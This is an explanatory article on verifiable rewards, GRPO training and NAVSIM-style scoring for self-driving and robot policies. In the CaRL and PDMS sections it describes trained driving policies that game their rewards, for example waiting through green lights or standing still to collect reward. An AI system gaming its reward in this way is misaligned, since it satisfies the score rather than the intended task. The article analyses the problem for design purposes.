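# Verifiable rewards and automated evaluation for self-driving and robot policies

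## What makes a reward verifiable, and how policies are trained on one

Self-driving cars and household robots run on policies, which are trained models that turn sensor input into actions. Training a policy by trial and error takes far more attempts than people could watch, as does testing it thoroughly. Developers therefore increasingly use a scorer, a program that takes a record of what the policy did and returns a number. The learning algorithm uses this number during training to determine which behaviour to make more frequent, and developers report it in testing as a measure of how good the policy is.

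Much of the method comes from work on language models, where programs check answers to mathematics problems and run tests on computer code. A program can check whether the answer to a sum is right. Checking whether a car drove safely is harder, and the result depends heavily on what the program measures.

### A car at a pedestrian crossing

A car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h as someone steps off the kerb. A policy controls the car, which engineers call the ego vehicle. The policy receives camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command, and outputs a path for the next few seconds. One run from this starting situation, real or simulated, is a rollout. The reward is the number that the scorer gives the rollout during training, for example 1 if the car hit nobody and 0 if it hit someone.

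Most driving policies start from imitation learning. Developers record human drivers and train the model to reproduce the drivers' actions from the camera footage. In the notation of the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training minimises the average of a loss L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ)) over the recorded examples, where oᵢ is an observation, yᵢ is the driver's action or path, and π(oᵢ) is the policy's output.

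That loss measures little besides closeness to the recording. Yang and colleagues point out that two paths can be equally far from the expert's even if one is smooth and the other repeatedly brakes hard for no reason. Errors also compound, because the data contain only situations that the human driver got into. A policy that brakes a little late at the crossing ends up nearer to the pedestrian than the human ever was, with no example of what to do there. For this reason, *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) treats a low error on recorded driving as necessary for competence but not proof of it.

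In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the scorer rates the result, and the algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more probable, so the policy is no longer trained to match a recording. In driving, this method is usually used to refine a policy that has already learned to drive passably by imitation, because a policy that always fails gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce.

Many current policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which build on a model of images and text and also output actions. The driving model in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) takes the car's past positions, camera images and text as input. A model for a robot arm typically takes images and an instruction such as "open the drawer". Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prism-GRPO* that some VLA models divide each direction of movement into bins and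 emit one token per direction, much as a language model emits one piece of a word after another. This similarity makes it natural to borrow training methods from language models, though Deng and colleagues warn that the transfer is harder than it looks.

Developers can test such a policy at the crossing in two ways. In open-loop evaluation, they give it a recorded moment and score the path it plans against recorded data. The plan has no effect on the policy's next input. In closed-loop evaluation, the car follows the plan, so the next camera image depends on where the plan has taken the car. If the policy brakes slightly late, an open-loop test records a small error, while in a closed-loop test the policy must also respond to the pedestrian now just in front of the bonnet.

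Current driving models do much better when their plans are scored on recorded scenes than when they have to drive. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of them had scores on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that rates four-second plans made from recorded scenes, and their plans for its turns succeeded in 86 to 95% of cases under a strict rule. When all six had to drive turns themselves, in three simulators that reconstruct real recordings, they passed 36% on average under a more lenient rule, and none passed more than 68% in any one simulator. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100%, so the turns were drivable. Replays don't use the simulator's images, so this result alone can't rule out poor images as the cause of the failures, but the paper's separate check found that rendering flaws did not account for them.

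NAVSIM hides the problem because its scenes lie on or near the path a human driver took, and the model's mistakes never carry it away from there. Rotating the car by only 4° at the entry to the junction, towards the model's vulnerable side, made the model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. When Gao and colleagues corrected the plans for the car's heading error on some of the failed turns, the model passed about half of them.

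### What a verifiable reward checks

Lambert and colleagues introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training language models. Their verification function takes a question and an answer and returns a constant α, which they set to 10, if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For school arithmetic, the function extracts the last number from the model's text and compares it with the known solution.

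Driving and robotics need a slightly wider definition because many of their scores fall between right and wrong. A verifiable reward is a training score that a fixed procedure computes by checking the outcome against a stated criterion. The same rollout always gets the same score because the procedure is fixed, and an outsider can use the stated criterion to work out what the score should be and find errors in the program. The procedure must check the outcome itself rather than predict what someone would think of it.

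A human preference, which is a person's judgement that one rollout is better than another, does not fit this definition. For example, a rater who watches two videos of the crossing might pick the gentler stop. A learned reward model does not fit either, because it is a network trained on many such judgements to give high scores to whatever people would probably prefer. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes training on verifiable rewards as keeping the same objective but replacing the reward model with a verification function, such as a test of whether the answer equals the correct one. Learned scores are still useful. Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often miss whether a lane change is natural or a car yields at the right moment, and nobody has a formula for either.

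*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the key advantage of verifiable rewards is that they have no reward-model error, and it names only one remaining way to fail, an output that passes the check without being correct. That is a fair summary for unit tests of code. A program runs the model's code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The procedure is fixed, the criterion is written down, and the code being tested is the same code people will later use. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about how the code behaves on untested inputs.

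A collision flag in a simulator satisfies the definition too. The simulator keeps a position, heading and size for every object, and at each time step a simple geometric check determines whether the ego vehicle's outline overlaps another. Because the flag is computed from these numbers, it verifies only the simulated state. Suppose the simulated car can brake at 7 m/s², and the policy has learned to brake as late and as hard as it can, stopping two metres short of a crossing. From 40 km/h, the braking takes just under 9 metres. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it takes more than 12, and the car stops about a metre and a half onto the crossing. The flag correctly reported no collision in the simulation, but whether the same holds on the road depends on how faithfully the simulator models brakes, pedestrians and the outlines of bodies, which the flag doesn't measure. A unit test doesn't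 have this gap, because it runs the actual code.

Suppose a robot has to open a drawer, and a vision model judges from the final camera image whether the drawer is open. This approach is useful because a real kitchen has no simulator state to read. Developers can fix the procedure by freezing the model's weights, but nobody has stated how far out the drawer must be to count as open. The result depends on the weights and on anything else in the image that affects the model's output. Asking whether the drawer has come out at least 15 centimetres supplies a criterion, but the model still estimates the distance from appearances, so its output is a learned reward. A sensor on the drawer's rail, or the position of the drawer's joint in a simulator, would give a verifiable reward for the same task. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since sensors also make errors, but a rail sensor's errors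 do not depend on how the scene looks to a camera.

Researchers do not always keep to this distinction. *CritiqueDriveVLM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes its training of a driving model as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but only part of the reward is verifiable. One component checks the format of the output, and another compares the final answer with the known one. The rest comes from a trained "verifier" network, which is a reward model by the definition above. It grades the driving model's reasoning on perception, logic and safety at 0, 0.5 or 1, and it learned to mark down errors from the grades of a much larger model.

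A reward depends only on what the program checks, however strict the check is. In *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about driving scenes, the program checks which option the model chose but not which camera images support the choice, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound inference.

### How GRPO turns scores into behaviour

A common way to train on such scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and rates each attempt against that prediction. GRPO needs no second network because it rates attempts by comparing them with one another.

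1. Sample a group. The policy produces G rollouts from the same start. It chooses actions with some randomness, so the rollouts differ. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question; Deng and colleagues use 8 rollouts per scene for robot arms.
2. Score each rollout, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
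5. Update the policy. The algorithm raises the probability of the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a probability by more than a set fraction in one update.
6. Penalise distance from the starting policy. The algorithm subtracts β × KL(π‖π_ref) from the quantity it maximises. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities differ from those of a reference policy, usually the one from which training began, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

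Suppose the policy drives the crossing four times and collides on the second and third rollouts, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 gives +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.5, gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. In the basic version, every action in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the car drove perfectly until the last second before one of the collisions, the update discourages its good driving along with its late braking. The policy can learn to distinguish the two only through comparisons over many groups of rollouts.

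If all four rollouts succeed, the mean is 1, and the differences from it and the standard deviation are all 0. The formula then divides zero by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations set the advantages to zero. The rewards therefore contribute nothing to the update. The same happens when all four rollouts hit the pedestrian, which is when the policy has most to learn.

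GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail. For a policy that succeeds with probability p, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance of this happening in a group of G rollouts as p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, the chance is below 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99, so a pass-or-fail reward provides less to learn from as the policy gets safer. To address this, Deng and colleagues add a bonus for execution quality, such as not knocking into other objects, and keep it small enough that every success still outranks every failure. On four simulated robot tasks, their method reached the same success rates with up to 56% fewer rollouts.

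Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which almost all rollouts have the same outcome. If seven rollouts in eight succeed and one ends in a collision, the collision gets an advantage of about −2.6 and each success about +0.4. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this extra weight as a bias that some researchers remove, and adds that removing it also weakens the signal from rare successes on hard problems. For driving, the strong push away from a rare collision seems worth keeping.

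GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group. Rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, so even if all four rollouts are bad, the policy is trained towards the two that scored higher. A scorer that is too harsh or too generous by the same amount on every rollout therefore does no harm, but one that ranks a worse rollout above a better one trains the policy towards the worse one.

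The distance penalty limits how far that can go by holding the policy near behaviour learned from people, but it also slows change where change is needed. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04. When Lambert and colleagues lowered the penalty in *Tulu 3*, their models moved further from the starting point and typically did worse on average across a broad set of tests, even though the reward was verifiable. Some robot training recipes still omit the penalty to encourage exploration, including the one Deng and colleagues build on.

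Reinforcement learning can be open-loop, meaning that the policy never sees where its plans would have led. In *FocusDrive* (2026), for example, the policy proposes several plans for one recorded scene, a rule-based driving score rates each plan, and GRPO reinforces the better ones. Gao and colleagues observe that most reinforcement learning used to refine driving models still relies on recorded states.

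### From a high score to a safe policy

Anyone who offers a high automated score as a reason to think a policy safe is relying on an argument with four premises.

1. The rule says what we want: rollouts that satisfy the criterion better are better driving. (A car that never sets off also hits nobody.)
2. The scorer reads the outcome correctly.
3. The simulated world responds as the real one would.
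4. The test situations are the ones that matter.

If any of these premises is false, an unsafe policy can score well. Verifiability helps most with the second premise, because other people can recompute the score. It also lets them inspect the first, because someone has had to write the criterion down. It doesn't help with the third or fourth. When the same scorer supplies both the training reward and the test result, training pushes the policy towards behaviour the scorer overrates, and the test then overrates the same behaviour.

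## Rule-based driving scores used as rewards

Many research groups now use the NAVSIM benchmark's Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) both to train driving policies and to test them. The formula fits on one line, so anyone can work out by hand which driving scores higher and compare that with what people want from a car.

### The NAVSIM score, term by term

In the test that *NAVSIM* (2024) describes, the policy receives camera and lidar data, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command (left, straight or right). It plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulated car follows the path on an overhead map, in steps of a tenth of a second, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The test is open-loop, so the policy plans only once. The scorer then computes five subscores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

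PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Collisions that happen while the car is standing still do not count, and neither do certain collisions from behind.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance the car covers along its route, divided by an estimate of the most it could safely have covered. The estimate comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that knows the exact position of everything in the scene.
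- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any step, the car would hit something within a set time by holding its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits.

The designers took the weights 5, 5 and 2 from PDM-Closed and from the 2023 challenge of nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator that runs on recorded traffic. They report that equal weights would not have changed the order of the top three entries in their own 2024 competition.

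NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so no amount of progress can make up for hitting a pedestrian. The three terms in the brackets can offset one another, but only to a limited extent. TTC is all or nothing and has the same weight as progress, so a plan that fails TTC but makes full progress only ties with an equally comfortable plan that passes TTC and makes no progress. Failing comfort lowers the score less, by as much as losing 40% of the possible progress.

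The benchmark applies the formula to each scene and then averages the results. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting averaged subscores into the formula instead. Suppose a policy hits a car in one of two scenes, leaves the road in the other, and is otherwise perfect. It scores 0 in both scenes, so its average score is 0, but its average NC and DAC are 0.5 each, and putting those into the formula would give 0.25.

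Suppose the car has stopped at the crossing, the pedestrian is most of the way across, and the policy proposes four plans. All four stay on the road and within the comfort limits.

| Plan | NC | EP | TTC | PDMS | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets off gently | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.83 | +1.09 |
| Sets off briskly and passes too close | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | +0.27 |
| Stays where it is | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | +0.27 |
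| Sets off at once and hits the pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.63 |

The group's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.306. The update correctly reinforces the gentle start most, but it also makes standing still and the near miss more likely, because both score above a mean that the collision has lowered. If a second gentle start replaced the collision, standing still and the near miss would each get an advantage of −1. A policy that still collides occasionally therefore also learns to stand still, and training discourages this only once collisions are rare.

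On the benchmark's standard test set, navtest, the recorded human drivers score 94.8 out of 100. A car that simply holds its speed and heading scores 20.6, partly because the designers removed the scenes where that works well. The best learned policy in the 2024 paper's main comparison scored 84.0. By 2026, learned policies had come within one point of the human score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6, *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5, and *DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.1.

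The result is less impressive than it sounds because the measure has gaps. The humans lose points almost entirely on progress, where they score 87.5, because their progress is measured against that of a planner with perfect knowledge. That planner, PDM-Closed, is less safe than the learned policy whose progress it helps set the standard for. In the comparison in *Driving on Registers*, it scores 94.6 for avoiding at-fault collisions, and the learned policy scores 99.1. PDMS also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs, so a policy that runs a red light loses no points unless it also comes too close to someone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found lights or signs in 65.1% of the navtest scenes.

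### The extended score and its second stage

NAVSIM's second version, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced, fills some of these gaps with the Extended PDM Score:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The new multipliers are driving-direction compliance (DDC), scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and traffic-light compliance (TLC), scored 0 or 1. The weighted mean now includes lane keeping (LK). History comfort (HC) replaces the old comfort term, and extended comfort (EC) falls to 0 when the policy's plan changes too abruptly from one moment to the next.

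A car that stays stopped at the crossing satisfies all the added terms, so its score rises from 7/12 (0.58) to 11/16 (0.69). Progress now makes up only 5/16 of the weighted mean, so a policy that covers two thirds of the possible distance loses about a tenth of the score.

EPDMS also has a forgiveness rule, which ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in the same scene. Cao and colleagues added this rule because map labels contain errors and because some violations are sensible, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. They concede that the rule could hide real failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

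The larger change is a second stage, which tests whether the policy can recover from its own deviations. Full closed-loop simulation with camera images is slow, so the benchmark uses follow-up situations prepared in advance.

1. The policy plans four seconds from a real recorded moment. The simulated car follows the plan, and the scorer computes a first score, s₁. Other vehicles now react to the car by a simple car-following rule, while pedestrians still follow the recording.
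2. Before any policy takes the test, the designers have rebuilt each scene in 3D from its recording and rendered camera views from points around the place where the human driver ended up. The points lie every 0.5 metres sideways, up to 2 metres on each side, and every 5 metres along the road. After filtering, about 12 views remain per scene on average.
3. The policy plans another four seconds from each of these views, and the scorer gives each plan a score, s₂ⁱ.
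4. Each second-stage score gets a weight that depends on how close its starting point xⁱ lies to the point x̂ where the first plan ended: wⁱ = exp(−‖xⁱ − x̂‖² / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.1 by default.
5. The final score is s₁ times the weighted average of the second-stage scores.

With distances in metres, a view half a metre from the endpoint gets 29% of the weight of one exactly there, and a view one metre away gets less than 1%. The nearest one or two views therefore determine most of the second-stage score.

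The whole procedure takes about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second run in nuPlan. Cao and colleagues compared its results with nuPlan's closed-loop scores for 83 planners and found an R² of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for a single stage. For this test they left traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort out of EPDMS, which nuPlan cannot score in closed loop. They do not claim that the results are linked to performance on real roads.

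Poor rendering could have made the second stage harder, so a policy trained only on real images was tested on both real and synthetic views. It scored 62.3 on the real first-stage views, 61.0 on synthetic copies of them, and 44.2 on the displaced second-stage views. Most of the drop comes from the car's changed position, and only a small part comes from image quality.

Scores on navhard, the set of difficult scenes that uses this procedure, are well below the maximum. On the official leaderboard of March 2026, PDM-Closed led with 56.6, and the best sensor-based policy, from *Driving on Registers*, scored 54.5. Three of the four best sensor-based policies made less progress in the first stage than the baseline that holds its speed and heading. That baseline is a poor standard because it leaves the road in more than half the scenes, and some caution is presumably right in hard traffic. Still,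 low progress is what one would expect from a formula that penalizes hesitation so little.

Later papers are hard to place on this scale. Ang and colleagues report 48.3 on navhard in May 2026 and describe it as matching the strongest reported result, and Xing and colleagues report 47.0 in August. Both figures are well below the leaderboard's best. Different versions of the test seem to be in use. PDM-Closed scores 51.3 on 244 starting scenes in one 2025 paper, but 56.6 on 450 scenes on the leaderboard. Cao and colleagues discourage self-reported scores for this reason, and note that even a newer version of a numerical software library can change the result.

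### Sums, products, limits and ranks

PDMS and EPDMS combine a product with a weighted sum. Designers can combine the parts of a score in other ways, and the choice affects which plan ranks higher and how easily a policy can learn from the score.

A weighted sum multiplies the score for each requirement by a weight and adds the results. A plan that fails one requirement still earns credit for the rest, so the learning algorithm always gets a usable signal. The drawback is that someone has to decide how much progress should offset a collision.

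When a driving score multiplies the essential requirements by a weighted mean of the other measures, failing any one requirement sets the score to zero. A plan cannot make up for that failure by doing well on the other measures, but a policy can make up for it with higher scores in other scenes. For example, if a policy raises its weighted mean from 0.7 to 0.9, its average score rises even if it starts failing an essential requirement in up to 22% of scenes.

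A constraint with a limit separates what the policy should maximise from what it must keep below a stated rate, such as leaving the road in at most 1% of rollouts. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, built this into GRPO. In their notation, J_R is the average reward, J_k is the rate at which the policy violates requirement k, and d_k is the limit. Training seeks the policy that maximises

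L = J_R − Σ λ_k (J_k − d_k)

while the multipliers λ_k adjust themselves. Each one works like a price. It rises as long as violations exceed the limit and falls once they drop below it, so nobody has to guess the right weight beforehand.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation complicates this. If the reward and costs are added together and then standardised, each multiplier is in effect rescaled by how much its term varies in the group. If one of eight plans leaves the road, the off-road cost has a standard deviation of 0.33. If the plans' rewards vary by only 0.05, leaving the road counts more than six times as much as the weight set by the multipliers. If the rewards vary by 0.33, it counts exactly as much as that weight. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardising each term separately before applying the multipliers.

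They started from a three-billion-parameter vision-language model already trained to drive by imitation, refined it on about 11,000 scenes, and tested it on navhard. For the constrained versions, they limited at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, and driving in the wrong direction to 1% each. The subscores below come from the first stage.

| Training | NC | DAC | EP | EPDMS, stage 1 | EPDMS, stage 2 |
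|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Product (EPDMS as the reward) | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Constraints, terms added first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constraints, terms standardised first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum drove further but left the road in over a third of the scenes. Training on EPDMS lowered EPDMS. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication in the score, which makes the reward zero when a plan fails any essential requirement, whatever else it did. The constrained versions did better in the first stage. PPO with the same constraints scored 0.737 in that stage and 0.536 in the second, the best second-stage result of any trained policy in the comparison. The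 improvement therefore seems to come more from the constraints than from GRPO.

Even the best GRPO version exceeded the limits in the test, with at-fault collisions in about 4% of first-stage scenes and departures from the road in 7%. Meeting the limits would still not have been reassuring by everyday standards, because one collision per hundred four-second scenes is one every 400 seconds. These scenes are, however, much harder than average driving.

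Ranked rules remove the need for exchange rates. The scorer compares two rollouts on the most important rule and looks at the next rule only to break a tie. If the order is collisions, drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort, the four plans at the crossing rank from best to worst as the gentle start, standing still, the near miss and the collision. GRPO requires numerical rewards, and giving the plans 3, 2, 1 and 0 points yields advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training now discourages the near miss, which PDMS scored the same as standing still, but it still encourages standing still. Because the points depend only on rank, a slightly smoother plan can gain as much as one that avoids a crash. The lower rules also matter only if plans can tie on the higher ones. If the first rule is a graded quantity such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian, two plans almost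 never tie on it, so progress almost never counts. The robot reward of Deng and colleagues is a ranking with two levels, because its quality bonus is too small to lift a failure above a success.

Graded quantities have their own use, because a term such as TTC discards how narrowly a plan passed. Temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that extend over time, provides a standard way to keep that information. Each formula has a robustness value, which measures the margin by which a rollout satisfies it. For the rule "always keep distance d", the value is the smallest margin over time:

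ρ = min over t of (distance(t) − d)

If d is 2 metres and the successive gaps are 6.0, 3.5, 2.4 and 3.1 metres, ρ is 0.4 metres. If the smallest gap were 1.5 metres, ρ would be −0.5 metres, meaning the car broke the rule. For "eventually", ρ is the largest margin over time, and for two rules joined by "and", it is the smaller of their two values.

A reward of this kind helps GRPO when every plan in a group passes, since the plans usually pass by different margins. However, the minimum depends only on the worst moment, so a car with one near miss gets the same value as a car with ten equally close ones. Taking the minimum of a rule in metres and a rule in metres per second also requires designers to choose scales, which act as weights. Unless designers also cap the value, the policy gets a higher reward the further the car stays from everyone, which again favours staying parked.

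### Training on the score without imitation

Training on EPDMS alone can work if the learner sees enough plans. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ZTRS*, trained a camera-based policy on EPDMS with no imitation at all. The policy chooses from a fixed menu of 16,384 four-second paths. Because each training scene is a recording, the scorer can rate every path on the menu in advance. The update then adjusts the probability of all of them at once, following the gradient

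g = Σₐ Ψ(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of path a in scene s, and Ψ(s, a) is the path's score after standardisation. A zero for most of the menu does no harm as long as some paths score well. When Li and colleagues updated on one sampled path at a time instead, the policy's EPDMS on navtest fell from 85.3 to 75.0. This fits the explanation that Girgis and colleagues give for their own failure with the product: a handful of sampled plans is too few for a reward that is so often zero.

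Li and colleagues built the set of candidate paths by clustering those in nuPlan's recordings, so "without imitation" applies only to how the policy chooses among paths that came from human drivers. They also left out of training the rule that excuses a violation when the human driver committed the same one, so the policy is penalized for repeating a human driver's violation.

The gains over imitation are small. In the same paper, a version that imitates human drivers scores 86.2 on navtest, slightly more than the reward-only version's 85.3. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders reconstructed street scenes, ZTRS completes 42.6% of its routes on average, against 38.0% for a comparable scorer trained with imitation. Their overall scores on the simulator are almost equal (28.9 and 28.6). On navhard, ZTRS scores slightly higher than the imitation-based policies in the paper's comparison,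 but its first-stage progress score is only 66.7, against 84.1 for an older imitation-trained policy.

Adding a term to the reward can improve one aspect of driving while worsening another. When Li and colleagues trained the policy on plain EPDMS, it kept changing its plan from one moment to the next and scored 53.8 on extended comfort. After they subtracted 0.2 from the reward for each abrupt change, extended comfort rose to 77.2, but progress fell from 89.3 to 84.1.

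### Why some policies waited at green lights

A policy can learn to wait for reward over a whole route, but NAVSIM's four-second plans are too short for this. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) studied this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with policies that receive the true positions of everything around them instead of camera images.

Roach is a planner trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward is a sum of terms for being close to a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules compute at every time step. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car keeps collecting the full reward for speed. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies trained with this reward learned to sit through the green phase and wait for the next red one. In most training runs this behavior eventually disappeared,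 but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably so that they would have to stop at the next red.

The replacement has one source of reward:

r_t = RC_t × Π p_t − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step t. The soft penalties p_t are factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision or another major infraction ends the episode, so the car can collect no more points. T subtracts one further point for collisions and running red lights. The car can collect at most 100 points over the route and gets none for waiting.

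Oddly, the formula penalizes a collision less the later it happens, because the car loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the route, plus one. Without the algorithm's discounting of later rewards, the penalty is 61 points for a crash after 40% of the route and 2 points for a crash after 99%.

The simpler reward gives the policy less guidance, and it did worse than Roach's reward with small updates but better with large ones. Jaeger and colleagues measured the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by penalties for infractions. With 256 samples per update, the policy scored 34 with Roach's reward and 21 with the new one. With 1,024 samples per update, the score with Roach's reward fell to 2, because on many routes the policy learned to stay still and collect the rewards for position and heading, while the score with the new reward rose to 38.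 Larger updates make it practical to run many simulators in parallel, so a reward that works with them makes training easier to scale. After 300 million samples, the policy trained with the new reward scored 64 on longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes between one and two kilometres long, where Roach with its original settings scored 22. A rule-based planner with inside information about the upcoming scenarios scored 73.

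On nuPlan's Val14 benchmark, which scores 15-second drives through recorded traffic, the method scored 91.3 when other cars followed their recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted to the car being tested. Diffusion Planner, the strongest planner in the comparison trained only by imitation, scored 89.6 and 82.7. The designers had to make the reward somewhat more complex for nuPlan, because a drive continues after the car has finished its route and can make no more progress. They added a small constant bonus for every moment without a major infraction.

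### Self-play at scale

In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the cars in a simulated town and learn from interacting with each other. Researchers at Apple used this method for GIGAFLOW, a policy that trained only on synthetic traffic and did well on standard benchmarks without training on them.

The reward in this line of work is a weighted sum, a form that CaRL might give reason to distrust. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) adapts its version from GIGAFLOW. The reward of car i is Rᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢʲ Rʲ, where the terms Rʲ include collisions, leaving the road and comfort. Each car gets its own random weights cᵢʲ at the start of each episode, and the policy receives them as an input. One network therefore learns to drive both cautiously and aggressively, and each car has to cope with neighbours that have many different driving styles.

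This suggests that adding terms together was not Roach's main problem. Roach rewarded the car at every step for matching a target speed set by a rule, and standing still at a red light was one way to match it. When the terms mostly penalize bad outcomes, the car gains less reward by waiting. With random weights, the designers also don't have to settle on one trade-off before training, though someone still has to choose the weights for the car being tested.

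Rowe and colleagues then had a camera-based policy learn from this one, first on crude renderings that show cars as plain boxes and later on real images. It scored 38.5 overall on HUGSIM without imitating any human path. The same network trained on human driving scored 35.7, or 38.1 with extra simulated data.

*Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, 2026) describes an open version of GIGAFLOW, which a group from Valeo, the research organisation KE:SAI and New York University released on 3 December 2026. Its policy has only 3.8 million parameters and no memory, and it trained for a trillion steps in CARLA's towns. The table compares it with other planners. GIGAFLOW and OpenGigaflow were not trained on either benchmark. The nuPlan figures for CaRL are newer than those in its paper and come from a version tuned for nuPlan.

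| Planner | nuPlan, reactive traffic | nuPlan, replayed traffic | CARLA longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGigaflow | 91.8 | 87.5 | 61 |
| GIGAFLOW | 93.8 | – | – |
| CaRL | 93.1 | 93.9 | 64 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.1 | 92.8 | – |
| PDM-Lite (rules) | – | – | 73 |

OpenGigaflow does better among cars that react than among replayed ones, while the imitation-trained planners in the same comparison show the opposite pattern. A plausible explanation is that OpenGigaflow was trained only among cars that respond to it, and replayed cars never give way.

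Charraut and colleagues also report that in self-play their cars drive about 680,000 kilometres, or three years of simulated driving, between infractions (collisions or leaving the road). They point out that every other car in that test runs the same policy, on maps it trained on, so the figure does not measure how well the policy would handle unfamiliar drivers or streets.

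## Driving rewards from human ratings, language and learned scorers

NAVSIM's scores depend on a labelled position for every object in the scene and on fixed rules about what counts as a fault. Both cause problems in unusual situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) gives the example of a flock of birds on the road, which is hard to label as an object with a position. It also notes that a car may have good reason to leave the road in an emergency, which PDMS scores as zero. Some researchers therefore base the reward on human ratings, on the words a model outputs along with its path, or on a trained network's predictions. A program still computes these rewards, but it verifies less of what they are meant to measure.

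### Scoring a plan against several rated drives

A recording shows only what one driver did. If that driver braked early and stopped for a pedestrian at a crossing, slowing down to let the pedestrian clear the road might have been just as good. Average distance error, the usual measure of imitation, would still penalise a plan that slowed down, because it is further from the recording.

Xu and colleagues at Waymo collected 4,021 segments of rare and difficult driving and had trained raters judge several possible paths in some of them. The rater first picks the moment when the car has to make a decision. A prediction model then proposes up to 64 five-second paths, software narrows them to fewer than a dozen varied ones, and the rater chooses three, including at least one good one. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary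 braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when several faults coincide.

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a new plan with these paths after 3 and 5 seconds. For a path with rating s, the plan gets

s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0), where e = max(Δ_lng / τ_lng, Δ_lat / τ_lat)

Δ_lng and Δ_lat are the plan's lengthwise and sideways distances from the rated path, and the τs are tolerances. For a car that starts at 40 km/h or more, the tolerances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. They are half as large for a car that is barely moving. The plan receives the highest of its three values at each time, and its final score is the average of those two results, with a minimum of 4.

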